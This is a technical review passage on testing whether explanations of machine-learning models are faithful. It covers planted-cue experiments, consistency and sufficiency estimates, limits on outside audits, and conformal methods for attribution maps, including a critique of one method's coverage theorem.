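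| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

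All four methods look perfect on the LSTM with the single-word cue. With the ordered pair, Gradient×Input is best on the LSTM and worst on BERT, and the reverse is true of the plain gradient. A tester therefore can't assume that a method's score for one combination of network and cue will hold for another.

The settings matter as much as the method. The integrated gradients scores in the table use a baseline that replaces every word with a placeholder for a hidden or unknown word. On BERT with the single-word cue, switching to a baseline of zeros lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.59, and switching to a placeholder for empty space lowers it to 0.28. The axioms could not determine which baseline to use, but a test with a planted word at least shows which one finds the word the network used.

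### Experiments from 2026

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied the network's reliance on a cue in steps. Their method scores human-readable concepts, such as smiling or blond hair, by hiding the part of the image that shows the concept and recording how the prediction changes. To test it, they planted a coloured block, with one colour per category, in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained one classifier at each rate. They measured each classifier's reliance on the block by comparing its accuracy on images without the block to its accuracy on images that contained it at the training rate. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less the method should attribute its predictions to the real concepts.

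The correlation was 0.85 for celebrity faces (26 concepts) and 0.82 for everyday scenes (103 concepts). TCAV, an older method that tests for concepts in a network's internal activity, had correlations of 0.27 for the faces and −0.42 for the scenes. Three versions of another method had negative correlations for the scenes.

These figures come from only 11 classifiers per dataset. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 from 11 pairs is about 0.51 to 0.96, and the calculation assumes random draws, whereas the researchers fixed the rates in advance. The test also checked only whether the average size of the concept scores fell, not whether the method could identify the block. The average could fall even if the scores ranked the concepts wrongly. When Tokas and colleagues compared the rankings with the effects of hiding separately marked concept regions, the correlations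 were lower, between 0.26 and 0.62.

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that take an image and a text together. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, searches for small edits that change the prediction. It then calculates how much the image, the text and their interaction each contributed, and flags inputs for which this division is unusual. In a set of handwritten digits paired with text, the researchers planted a line of text that gave away the answer in 2% of cases and a small corner marker in another 2%. They also planted a hospital marker in 6% of 2,182 chest X-ray studies. Of the planted cases, they evaluated only those in which the classifier had followed the cue against contrary evidence.

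At the most lenient of three thresholds, the method flagged 81.0% of the cases with a text cue and all those with an image cue. It also flagged 4.4% of the digits and 6.7% of the X-ray studies that had no cue. At the middle threshold, it raised no false alarms but detected only 73.8% of the text cues. The groups were very small, however, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-ray studies in each. The researchers ran the method three times on every input, so the false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% represent 2 of 45 runs and 2 of 30. The method also benefited from the cues being rare, since a cue that occurred in half of all cases would no longer make the division unusual. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected.

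### What 59 successes would guarantee

Planted features make it possible to put a statistical guarantee on the faithfulness of explanations, at least in the test setting. Suppose a tester decides in advance that an explanation succeeds if at least 90% of its attribution falls in the altered region. The tester then draws 59 independent cases, and the method succeeds in all of them. If its true failure rate were 5%, the probability of this would be

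$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048,$$

and for higher failure rates it would be lower still. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 successes the probability is 0.051, which just misses. In general, showing that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

successes without a failure. For a limit of 1%, that is 299. If one failure occurs, the tester needs 93 cases instead of 59 for the 5% limit.

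The same formula gives only loose bounds for small samples. With no false alarms in 15 digit inputs, the true rate in the experiment by Hasić and colleagues could still be as high as 18%, and with none in 10 X-ray studies it could be as high as 26%. Running the method three times on the same inputs doesn't triple the number of independent cases.

The claim the tester wants to make determines what counts as a case. If all 59 cases are photographs explained on one network, the guarantee covers further photographs on that network. To cover other networks, the tester has to train 59 of them, each with a newly drawn cue. Results can vary widely between networks. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on the version of the beer reviews with useless articles in the second half, all with over 97% accuracy. The informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation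 of 25.7 percentage points. In one network they received nearly all the attention, so testing a thousand reviews on that network alone would have given a precise result far from the average. Bastings and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of network, dataset and cue, so their scores don't show how much retraining would change them.

Even with enough networks, the guarantee covers only models and cues drawn in the same way as the tested ones. This restriction is more serious for faithfulness than for accuracy. To estimate accuracy, a bank can sample last year's applicants and hope that next year's will be similar. But nobody has a list of the shortcuts that networks learn from real data, so they can't be randomly sampled. The tester chooses the cues instead, and the failure rate depends on that choice. The tested networks also learned from altered data, so the guarantee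 doesn't cover the model the bank actually uses.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a more modest use, as a dry run before explaining the real model. Developers train similar models that must use a known feature, then check whether their chosen explanation method finds it. Researchers have adapted the idea to language models by editing facts to test rationales and by putting hints in prompts to test chain-of-thought.

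### Are planted cues too easy?

Natural shortcuts are often subtler than an invented word that determines the label every time. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier tests with planted text covered only extreme cases. They used actors' names in film reviews instead, and varied the share of the training data that contained them. When that share was 0.3%, inserting the name of an actor associated with negative reviews lowered a language model's accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. In tests on 1,000 reviews with each of four models, LIME and a new method based on the model's internal components separated such names from random ones better than integrated gradients did. Actors' names are a more realistic cue, but the correct explanation is less certain because the name changed the prediction in only some reviews. An explanation that gives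 the name a low score may therefore be right.

A more basic difference is that the tester knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one category. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other categories. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's category, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue was added.

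When the tag was in the image, attribution maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, both for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks that ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for relying networks and 0.76 for normal ones, where 1 means identical. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

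Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew such cues might be present. The only group that leaned towards rejection, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores, which measure a model's reliance on concepts named in advance.

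Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this. They found the similarity scores hard to interpret because, in one of their checks, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 and an ideal map 1.000. For their own test, they trained 100 networks with a cue and 100 without, for each of three cues. They then trained a second classifier to tell from integrated gradients maps whether a network had been trained with the cue. On maps from 60 networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% for another. It succeeded on the second set even with images that had no cue and belonged to unaffected categories, where a person would see nothing unusual.

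The maps thus contain information about reliance that people miss. But the second classifier was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on that same cue was known. Someone who doesn't suspect a cue has no such networks to train on, so Cardozo and colleagues' result doesn't show that attributions can reveal an unsuspected cue.

The objection that planted cues are too easy to find casts doubt on a method's successes much more than on its failures. If natural cues are harder to find, a method will fail on them at least as often as it fails on planted ones. Zhou and colleagues accordingly present their criteria as necessary conditions and compare the tests to the unit tests programmers run on small pieces of code. On BERT, Gradient×Input failed to rank the single planted word first in 41% of the film reviews, although that word alone determined the label, so it would be unwise to rely on the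 method for subtler cues.

This reply holds only if the planted cue is easier for the method to find than a natural one. That is plausible for a single word, but less so for a blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight. A method that misses the blur might still find a natural cue with a definite shape, such as a ruler in a medical photograph. A method that finds an easy planted cue may also fail on a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, Gradient×Input found the single planted word every time, but its score fell to 0.35 when the word mattered only if another word was present.

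## Estimating faithfulness from a sample of explanations

Tests with planted features cover models that researchers trained for the purpose. A bank would rather check explanations of the model it already uses, on its own applicants. Dasgupta and colleagues developed a way to do this that is the closest analogue to testing a classifier on held-out cases. The tester draws a sample of cases, records the model's prediction and the explanation for each, and checks whether the explanations are consistent with the predictions. Nobody has to supply the true reasons, because the tester compares the explanations only with the model's own predictions.

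### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues treat an explanation as a property of the input. In their example, a classifier names the habitat in a landscape photograph, and the explanation for "savannah" is "contains a zebra". Here $f(x)$ is the prediction on case $x$, $e(x)$ is the explanation, and $\mu$ is the distribution the cases are drawn from.

Consistency means that cases with the same explanation have the same prediction. For a single case $x$, it is the probability

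$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x)\ \big|\ e(x') = e(x)\big).$$

Sufficiency means that the prediction is the same wherever the stated property holds, even if the other case has a different explanation:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(f(x') = f(x)\ \big|\ e(x) \text{ holds for } x'\big).$$

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra next to a baobab, and its explanation is "contains a baobab tree". The photograph counts towards the sufficiency of the zebra explanation but not towards its consistency. Averaging either probability over all cases gives a single figure for the whole explanation system.

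Consistency and sufficiency can differ on real data. In the Adult dataset of census records, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One short rule served as the explanation for 2,364 people in the test data, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so the estimated consistency is 1. The rule also held for many people who were given other explanations. The model predicted a low income for 7,049 of the 7,438 people who met the rule, so the estimated sufficiency is 0.95. If nobody used these test cases to choose the rule, the calculation for a classifier's error rate applies directly and gives a 95% interval for sufficiency of about 0.942 to 0.953.

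Consistency also measures how well someone could guess the prediction from the explanation alone. If 90% of photographs with the zebra explanation are classified as savannah and 10% as grassland, two such photographs chosen at random have the same prediction with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Someone who always guessed savannah would be right 90% of the time. When there are only two possible predictions, consistency can't fall below 0.5, however poor the explanations are.

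### Anchors

Some explanation methods are designed for sufficiency. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that almost guarantees it. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that have the same prediction, which is exactly local sufficiency.

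The algorithm starts from an empty rule and adds conditions. It queries the model on altered inputs that meet the rule until there is high confidence that the rule's precision meets the target, which was 95% in the experiments. Each anchor therefore has its own statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers the altered inputs, not real cases. For reviews, the altered inputs are sentences in which similar words of the same grammatical type replace the words outside the rule.

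The guarantee held fairly well on real test cases. Across three datasets and three types of model, average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. However, the average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases. For one prediction that almost any change to the input would have reversed, the anchor needed nine conditions. A rule that lists every feature value has perfect precision, but it gives the user no information about other cases.

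### The estimator and its error

To estimate consistency or sufficiency for a whole system, the tester takes each sampled case in turn, finds the other sampled cases to which its explanation applies, and records the share with the same prediction. The estimate is the average of these shares:

$$\widehat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(N_i > 1)\, \frac{A_i - 1}{N_i - 1}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of sampled cases to which the explanation of case $i$ applies, and $A_i$ is the number of those with the same prediction as case $i$. Both counts include case $i$, so the formula subtracts 1 from each. If ten photographs have the zebra explanation, nine classified as savannah and one as grassland, each savannah photograph scores 8/9 and the grassland photograph scores 0, for an average of 0.8. A case whose explanation applies to no other sampled case also scores 0.

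Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean-squared error of this estimate by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{M} - m)^2\big] \le \frac{4}{n} + \Big(\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\, e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2,$$

where $m$ is the true value, $p(\pi)$ is the share of cases that have explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the share to which it applies. For consistency, the two shares are equal.

The term $4/n$ limits the variance, which is how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The squared term limits the bias. An explanation that applies to a share $q$ of cases applies to none of the other $n-1$ sampled cases with probability $(1-q)^{n-1}$. When that happens, the case it explains scores 0 even if the explanation is perfect, so rare explanations pull the estimate down.

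The variance limit holds for consistency, because each case has only one explanation and replacing it changes the estimate by at most $4/n$. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same limit for sufficiency, but it can fail there because one case may meet the conditions of many explanations. For example, a vast collection of photographs might all have the same prediction, while each has its own explanation that holds only for that photograph and for the same rare photograph, which makes up a thousandth of all draws. True sufficiency is 1. A sample of 1,000 lacks the rare photograph 37% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0, so the mean-squared error is about 0.37, above the formula's limit of 0.14. A guarantee for sufficiency would need a further condition to exclude such overlaps.

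### How many cases does it take?

To turn the bound into a sample size, Dasgupta and colleagues give a simpler rule. With $K$ possible explanations, the mean-squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$n \ge K \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon} \ln\frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 64 explanations and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $64 \times 120 \times 3.40$, or about 26,100 cases. That is a lot for little precision, since a mean-squared error of 0.1 means a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

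The rule requires far more cases than necessary. For consistency, each term in the bias sum is at most $0.37/(n-1)$, whatever the share $p(\pi)$. With 64 explanations and 100 cases, the bias is at most 0.24, and the original bound gives $0.04 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.1$, so 100 cases are enough for the same guarantee. Reducing the typical error to a more useful 0.05 takes about 1,700 cases.

An experiment with decision trees supports the smaller numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues trained trees with 64 to 2,048 leaves on the Adult data and used the path through the tree as the explanation. Since that path determines the prediction, true consistency and sufficiency are both 1. For the tree with 64 leaves, the estimate was accurate with very few cases. For the tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. The simple rule would require 14 million cases for an error of 0.1,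 while the original bound allows a bias of up to 0.18 at 4,300 cases.

A sample of 4,300 cases would give an interval for a classifier's error rate of at most about 1.5 percentage points on either side, no matter how complicated the classifier was. Estimating the faithfulness of explanations requires a larger sample as the number of different explanations grows.

### When no sample is large enough

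If every case has its own explanation, no sample is large enough to estimate faithfulness. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that divides an infinite set of cases equally between two predictions. The first explainer gives every case a different explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. The second sorts the cases into pairs with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 0.5.

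A random finite sample almost never contains both members of a pair. With either explainer, the tester therefore sees a different explanation for every case, and the samples can look identical. No estimator can tell the perfect explainer from the one at 0.5, however many cases the tester draws.

The same problem shows up in an experiment with film reviews. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify reviews as positive or negative and compared four ways of highlighting words. These are average estimates from five samples of 1,000 reviews:

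| Method | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Highlighting all words has a true value of 1.0 on both measures, since two reviews with the same words have the same prediction. But no two sampled reviews matched, so both estimates were 0.0. The first-word method's estimated consistency of 0.37 must also be too low, because with two possible predictions the true value is at least 0.5.

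A tester could show this by computing the estimate twice, scoring the unmatched cases once as 0 and once as 1. For the all-words method, this would give a range from 0 to 1, which shows that the sample contains no information about that method's faithfulness.

### Rounding and changes of population

SHAP has the same difficulty, since its scores are rarely identical for two people. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, but on the Adult data its estimated consistency was 0.02. When they rounded the scores to two decimal places, the estimate rose to 0.11, and with one decimal place to 0.95. Keeping only the sign of each score gave 0.68. On a chess dataset, the estimate was still 0.0 with one decimal place and 0.33 with signs alone.

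Rounding makes explanations repeat, so the tester can compare them, but the test then covers the rounded explanations instead of the originals. Rounded scores no longer determine the exact output, so their true consistency may be below 1. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of rounding because the best one varies between datasets. The tester should then use one sample to choose the rounding and another to estimate consistency, since the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

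The results also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one group (0.934) and rounded SHAP scores had the highest in the other (0.885). A bank that chose the most consistent method for last year's applicants could therefore find that another method is more consistent for this year's.

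### What an outside auditor can check

A bank can run these tests on as many cases as it has. Rejected applicants who suspect its explanations are misleading have much less information. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors with similarly limited access, such as a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their decision letters. The auditor sees the decision and explanation for each case in a random sample, but cannot query the model on other inputs.

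In their framework, an explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the case and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the model there. For an anchor, the region is the set of cases that meet the rule, and $g_x$ always gives the same answer. For LIME and gradient methods, $g_x$ is linear and the region is usually implicit. The local loss is the share of the region where the simple classifier is wrong:

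$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big(g_x(x') \ne f(x')\ \big|\ x' \in R_x\big).$$

An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision. The auditor sets a threshold $\gamma$ and estimates the share of cases whose local loss is at least $\gamma$. An average loss would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

Even the local loss can miss errors close to the explained case. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the sampled points lay far from the case, where the simple model matched the original better, so a good score for the neighbourhood did not mean the match was good near the case.

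The difficulty of an audit depends mainly on locality ($\lambda$), the share of the population inside the smallest region. The auditor can check an explanation only against other sampled cases in its region. If the region contains one person in a million, the auditor has to sample about a million people to expect one from that region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove bounds in both directions. An auditor can succeed by splitting the sample in two and checking the explanations in one half against the cases in the other. Apart from constants and logarithms, this takes

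$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda \gamma^2 \varepsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance for the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ is the tolerance for the estimated share. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_1$ at 0.1, the second term is already a million. In the other direction, for every auditor there is some classifier and some anchor-style explainer that the auditor will misjudge at least a third of the time, unless the sample is nearly proportional to $1/\lambda$ or larger. This is a worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be easier to audit.

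Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 30 features, that is about one case in 69 trillion. The rule that covered 7,438 people in the Adult data suggests that anchors on data with few features are much easier to audit. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because it is unclear which region its scores describe.

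### What more access would achieve

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. If auditors could query the model on inputs of their choice, they could generate 1,000 cases inside even a very small region and measure how often the explanation fails. But that failure rate would apply to the generated cases, as an anchor's guarantee does, and real applicants might differ from them.

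Auditing an anchor requires estimating the average prediction in each case's neighbourhood. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) prove that this can be impossible even for someone who knows the classifier completely. The average depends on how common different cases are within each neighbourhood, and when there are too many separate neighbourhoods, no finite sample is enough to estimate this for all of them.

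Cryptography can help with a different worry, that a company uses one model for decisions and another for explanations. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the company first commits to a model without revealing it. With each explanation, it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran LIME correctly on that model and reveals nothing else about the model. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. A valid proof gives customers strong assurance that the company ran the agreed calculation, but LIME's linear approximation may still describe the model poorly.

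### Does either property amount to faithfulness?

SHAP's consistency is perfect because its scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two cases with the same scores must have the same output. If a software error moved every score one column to the right, the score for income would appear next to debts. The sums wouldn't change, so consistency would still be perfect, even though the scores would be matched to the wrong features.

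An explanation can even be perfectly consistent without mentioning any features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of one that merely repeats the prediction. A less obvious trick is to highlight the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) formally defines this problem, in which the choice of features reveals the label.

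Low consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. In a linear loan model, the gradient is the same for every applicant and describes exactly how the score responds to each feature. But approved and rejected applicants share this explanation, so its consistency can be as low as 0.5.

Sufficiency is closer to faithfulness when explanations are rules, because a reader would expect the prediction to hold wherever the rule does. If it often doesn't, the rule is wrong as a statement of what is enough. But high sufficiency can come from correlation. Suppose the habitat classifier uses only dry grass, and every photograph of a zebra also shows dry grass. "Contains a zebra" then has a sufficiency of 1, even though zebras don't affect the prediction. Sufficiency can also be high because one prediction is common. If a bank approves 90% of applicants, the empty explanation "submitted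 an application" has a sufficiency of 0.82, so testers should compare their results with that baseline.

Günther and colleagues propose, as a different minimum requirement, that an explanation should rule out some possible behaviour of the model on other cases. They prove that SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Seeing exact SHAP scores for any finite number of cases doesn't let a user exclude any pattern of predictions that was previously possible on a finite set of new cases. If the user knows that the tree has a limited depth, the scores do exclude some patterns. Anchors with less than perfect precision also fail for trees of unlimited depth. They can still be useful, because the test counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. If an anchor has 95% precision, the model will probably give the same prediction for the next applicant who meets its conditions.

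## Conformal prediction applied to attributions

Tests of consistency and sufficiency measure how good a given set of explanations is, whereas conformal prediction lets the user set an acceptable failure rate and adjusts the size of its output to meet that rate. Researchers mostly use it for predictions, but explanations need separate calibration because a guarantee for predictions does not extend to them. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this with two models that differ only in the weight they give to a feature that is always zero in the test data, so their accuracy and coverage are identical.

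### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a model predicts monthly rents, and a user wants an interval around each prediction that contains the actual rent 80% of the time. The developer trains the model on part of the data and keeps nine other flats for calibration. Each of these flats gets a score for the model's error, the simplest being the absolute difference between the actual and predicted rent. Sorted, the nine scores are 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 90, 120 and 200 dollars.

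With $n$ calibration cases and an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$, the quantile rule picks the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

Here $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth score is 120. If the model predicts a rent of $1,000 for a new flat, the interval runs from $880 to $1,120.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new flat's unknown error with the other nine. If nothing distinguishes the new flat from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is at most 120 if it is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10. A poor model has larger errors and so gets wider intervals, but its coverage is still at least 80%. For 95% coverage, the developer needs at least 19 calibration cases. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee that coverage.

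The counting argument requires the ten flats to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If rents rise sharply after calibration, the error for the new flat will probably be one of the largest, and the guarantee fails.

Coverage holds on average over both new cases and calibration samples. The model could be wrong by more than $120 about every penthouse and still reach 80% overall if penthouses are rare. A developer who draws nine easy flats for calibration gets intervals that are too narrow for most later flats. The coverage a developer gets has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points with nine calibration cases, compared with about 0.7 points with 1,000 cases and a 95% target.

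### From intervals to parts of an image

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses the same idea to decide how much of an attribution map to show. The method starts with a trained image classifier and an attribution method that scores every pixel. It aims to select a region of each new image that is enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction, with a failure rate the user chooses.

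For each calibration image, they keep the pixels whose scores reach a threshold $\tau$ and replace the others with a fixed baseline, which in their experiments is the average colour of the training images. They then look for the highest threshold at which the classifier still gives its original prediction:

$$\sigma_i = \sup\{\tau : \text{pixels of image } i \text{ scoring at least } \tau \text{ give the original prediction}\}.$$

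In practice, the method keeps the top 1% of pixels, then the top 2%, and so on up to 99%. A high $\sigma_i$ means a few top-ranked pixels were enough.

The method then takes a quantile of these thresholds, which must be a low one because a lower threshold keeps more of the image. If nine calibration images had thresholds of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, an 80% target would select the eighth highest, 0.3. The explanation for every new image is then the set of pixels that score at least 0.3.

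Like the tests by Dasgupta and colleagues, this method uses the model's own predictions in place of labels, but it runs the classifier on masked images instead of comparing real cases.

Scattered pixels are hard to read, so Alkhatib and Lowry also tried dividing each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. This version keeps a patch if enough of its pixels reach the threshold. A third version uses patches and also rescales each image's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which helps because a single threshold has to work for every image. A fourth version adds up pixel scores from the highest down and stops at a calibrated total.

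### Results at the 95% level

The experiments used five attribution methods and six image datasets. The methods were KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, FastSHAP (a network trained in advance to estimate Shapley values quickly) and GradientSHAP (which estimates them from gradients). The table gives Alkhatib and Lowry's results for single pixels with a 95% target. The first number in each cell is the average percentage of the image that the region covers. The second is the fidelity, the percentage of test images for which the region reproduces the original prediction.

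| Images | KernelSHAP | FastSHAP | GradientSHAP | Gradient | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 94.8 / 95.8 | 30.2 / 86.9 | 95.3 / 90.5 | 82.4 / 89.9 | 95.7 / 90.7 |
| Playing cards | 99.2 / 98.9 | 91.3 / 93.6 | 97.0 / – | 85.8 / – | 97.7 / – |
| Dogs and cats | 95.7 / 100 | 18.9 / 88.7 | 88.4 / 78.7 | 79.3 / 89.8 | 89.9 / 80.6 |
| Imagenette | 95.8 / 96.0 | 37.4 / 84.8 | 79.5 / 90.2 | 67.4 / 87.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 |
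| Flowers | 97.7 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 98.1 | 99.2 / 81.1 | 98.0 / 84.5 | 99.0 / 78.8 |
| Pets | 98.9 / 99.0 | 82.3 / 87.6 | 98.2 / 84.6 | 82.1 / 88.0 | 98.1 / 84.8 |

Three fidelity figures for playing cards are missing because the published ones match FastSHAP's results at other confidence levels and so appear to be a copying error.

Only KernelSHAP reaches the 95% target throughout, but its regions average between 92.8% and 99.6% of the image across all four versions of the method. For the animals, the average is 94.8% with a standard deviation of 22.2 percentage points, the largest possible for shares with that average. A spread this large can arise only if almost every region is either the whole image or empty, with whole-image regions far more common.

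This method can give coverage to any set of scores, including random ones. Alkhatib and Lowry point out that an explainer with random scores may end up keeping the entire input. So when the 95% guarantee holds, users can't tell from it whether the attributions are any good. The size of the region is more informative. FastSHAP's scores seem to rank pixels usefully for dogs and cats, where the average region covers less than a fifth of the image, but not for flowers, where it covers 99.6%.

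Using patches with rescaled scores brought fidelity closer to the target, with values from 90.0% to 96.6%. FastSHAP's regions then covered 27% of the image for animals and 90% for flowers.

### Does the theorem hold?

Alkhatib and Lowry state as a theorem that the method has at most an $\varepsilon$ probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the prediction. At the 95% level, fidelity should then be about 95% or higher, but FastSHAP's was 84.8% on Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten categories. Sampling error is far too small to explain this 10.2-point shortfall, since with 2,924 calibration images and 1,001 test images it would typically shift the figure by about 0.8 percentage points. The printed quantile rule is also off by one, but this lowers fidelity by about 0.1 points at most.

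The counting argument proves that the common threshold is at or below the new image's own threshold $\sigma$ about 95% of the time. The proof then treats this as equivalent to preserving the prediction, which is valid only if a prediction that is preserved at one threshold is also preserved at every lower one. But a lower threshold keeps more pixels, and the extra pixels can change the prediction.

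Suppose four patches of a photograph add 10, −8, −6 and 5 to a classifier's score for "dog", and the classifier outputs "dog" when the total is positive. An attribution method ranks the patches by the size of their effect, ignoring the sign.

| Patches kept | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | dog |
| 10, −8 | 2 | dog |
| 10, −8, −6 | −4 | not dog |
| 10, −8, −6, 5 | 1 | dog |

The highest threshold that preserves this image's prediction keeps only the first patch. If the common threshold keeps three, it is below the image's own threshold, so the image counts as a success in the proof even though the classifier no longer predicts "dog".

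If the method ranked the patches by signed value, the order would be 10, 5, −6, −8. The totals would be 10, 15, 9 and 1, and the prediction would hold throughout. With this kind of ranking, the theorem's assumption is correct for any two-class model that adds up contributions. The total rises as the positive contributions are added and then falls to its final value, so once it gives the final prediction, it continues to do so. In a deep network, the effect of one patch depends on which others are visible, and no ranking is certain to avoid the problem.

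This can explain the shortfall. The counting argument requires only exchangeability, so if the Imagenette images were divided at random, the common threshold was low enough for about 95% of the test images. Only 84.8% kept their prediction, so about a tenth must have lost it at the common threshold even though they kept it at a higher one. Alkhatib and Lowry do not report how often this happened, so the explanation is an inference, but other results fit it. GradientSHAP's regions for flowers kept 99.2% of the pixels on average, yet the prediction changed for 18.9% of the images, which suggests that the classifier reacts erratically when a few pixels are missing. With such a classifier, trying up to 99 regions and recording the smallest one that works will often select a region that works only by chance. The shortfall was smaller when whole patches were masked, which leaves fewer isolated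 holes in the image.

### What a repair would cost

One repair is to define $\sigma_i$ as the highest threshold at which the prediction survives both there and at every lower threshold, rather than just the highest threshold that preserves the prediction. This makes the step in the proof valid, but it also makes the regions larger, since a single failure at a low threshold rules out everything above it. In the dog example, the only safe choice is to keep all four patches.

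Another repair uses conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other measurable losses, such as the share of tumours that a screening program misses. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the prediction for image $i$ changes at setting $\lambda$ and 0 if it doesn't, with larger values of $\lambda$ keeping more pixels. For a target failure rate $\alpha$, the rule picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

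$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha.$$

The 1 is added in case the new image fails. Unlike the original method, this rule counts how many calibration images fail at the common setting. A threshold at which 15% of the calibration images lost their prediction would therefore not meet a 5% target.

The standard guarantee for this rule still assumes that the loss never rises as $\lambda$ grows. Without that assumption, searching over many settings can select one that passes only by luck. Suppose there are 100 settings, each with a true failure rate of 8%, and their failures are independent. With 100 calibration images and a 5% target, each setting has a 9% chance of passing. At least one of the 100 will almost certainly pass, so the tester will end up with a setting that fails 8% of the time.

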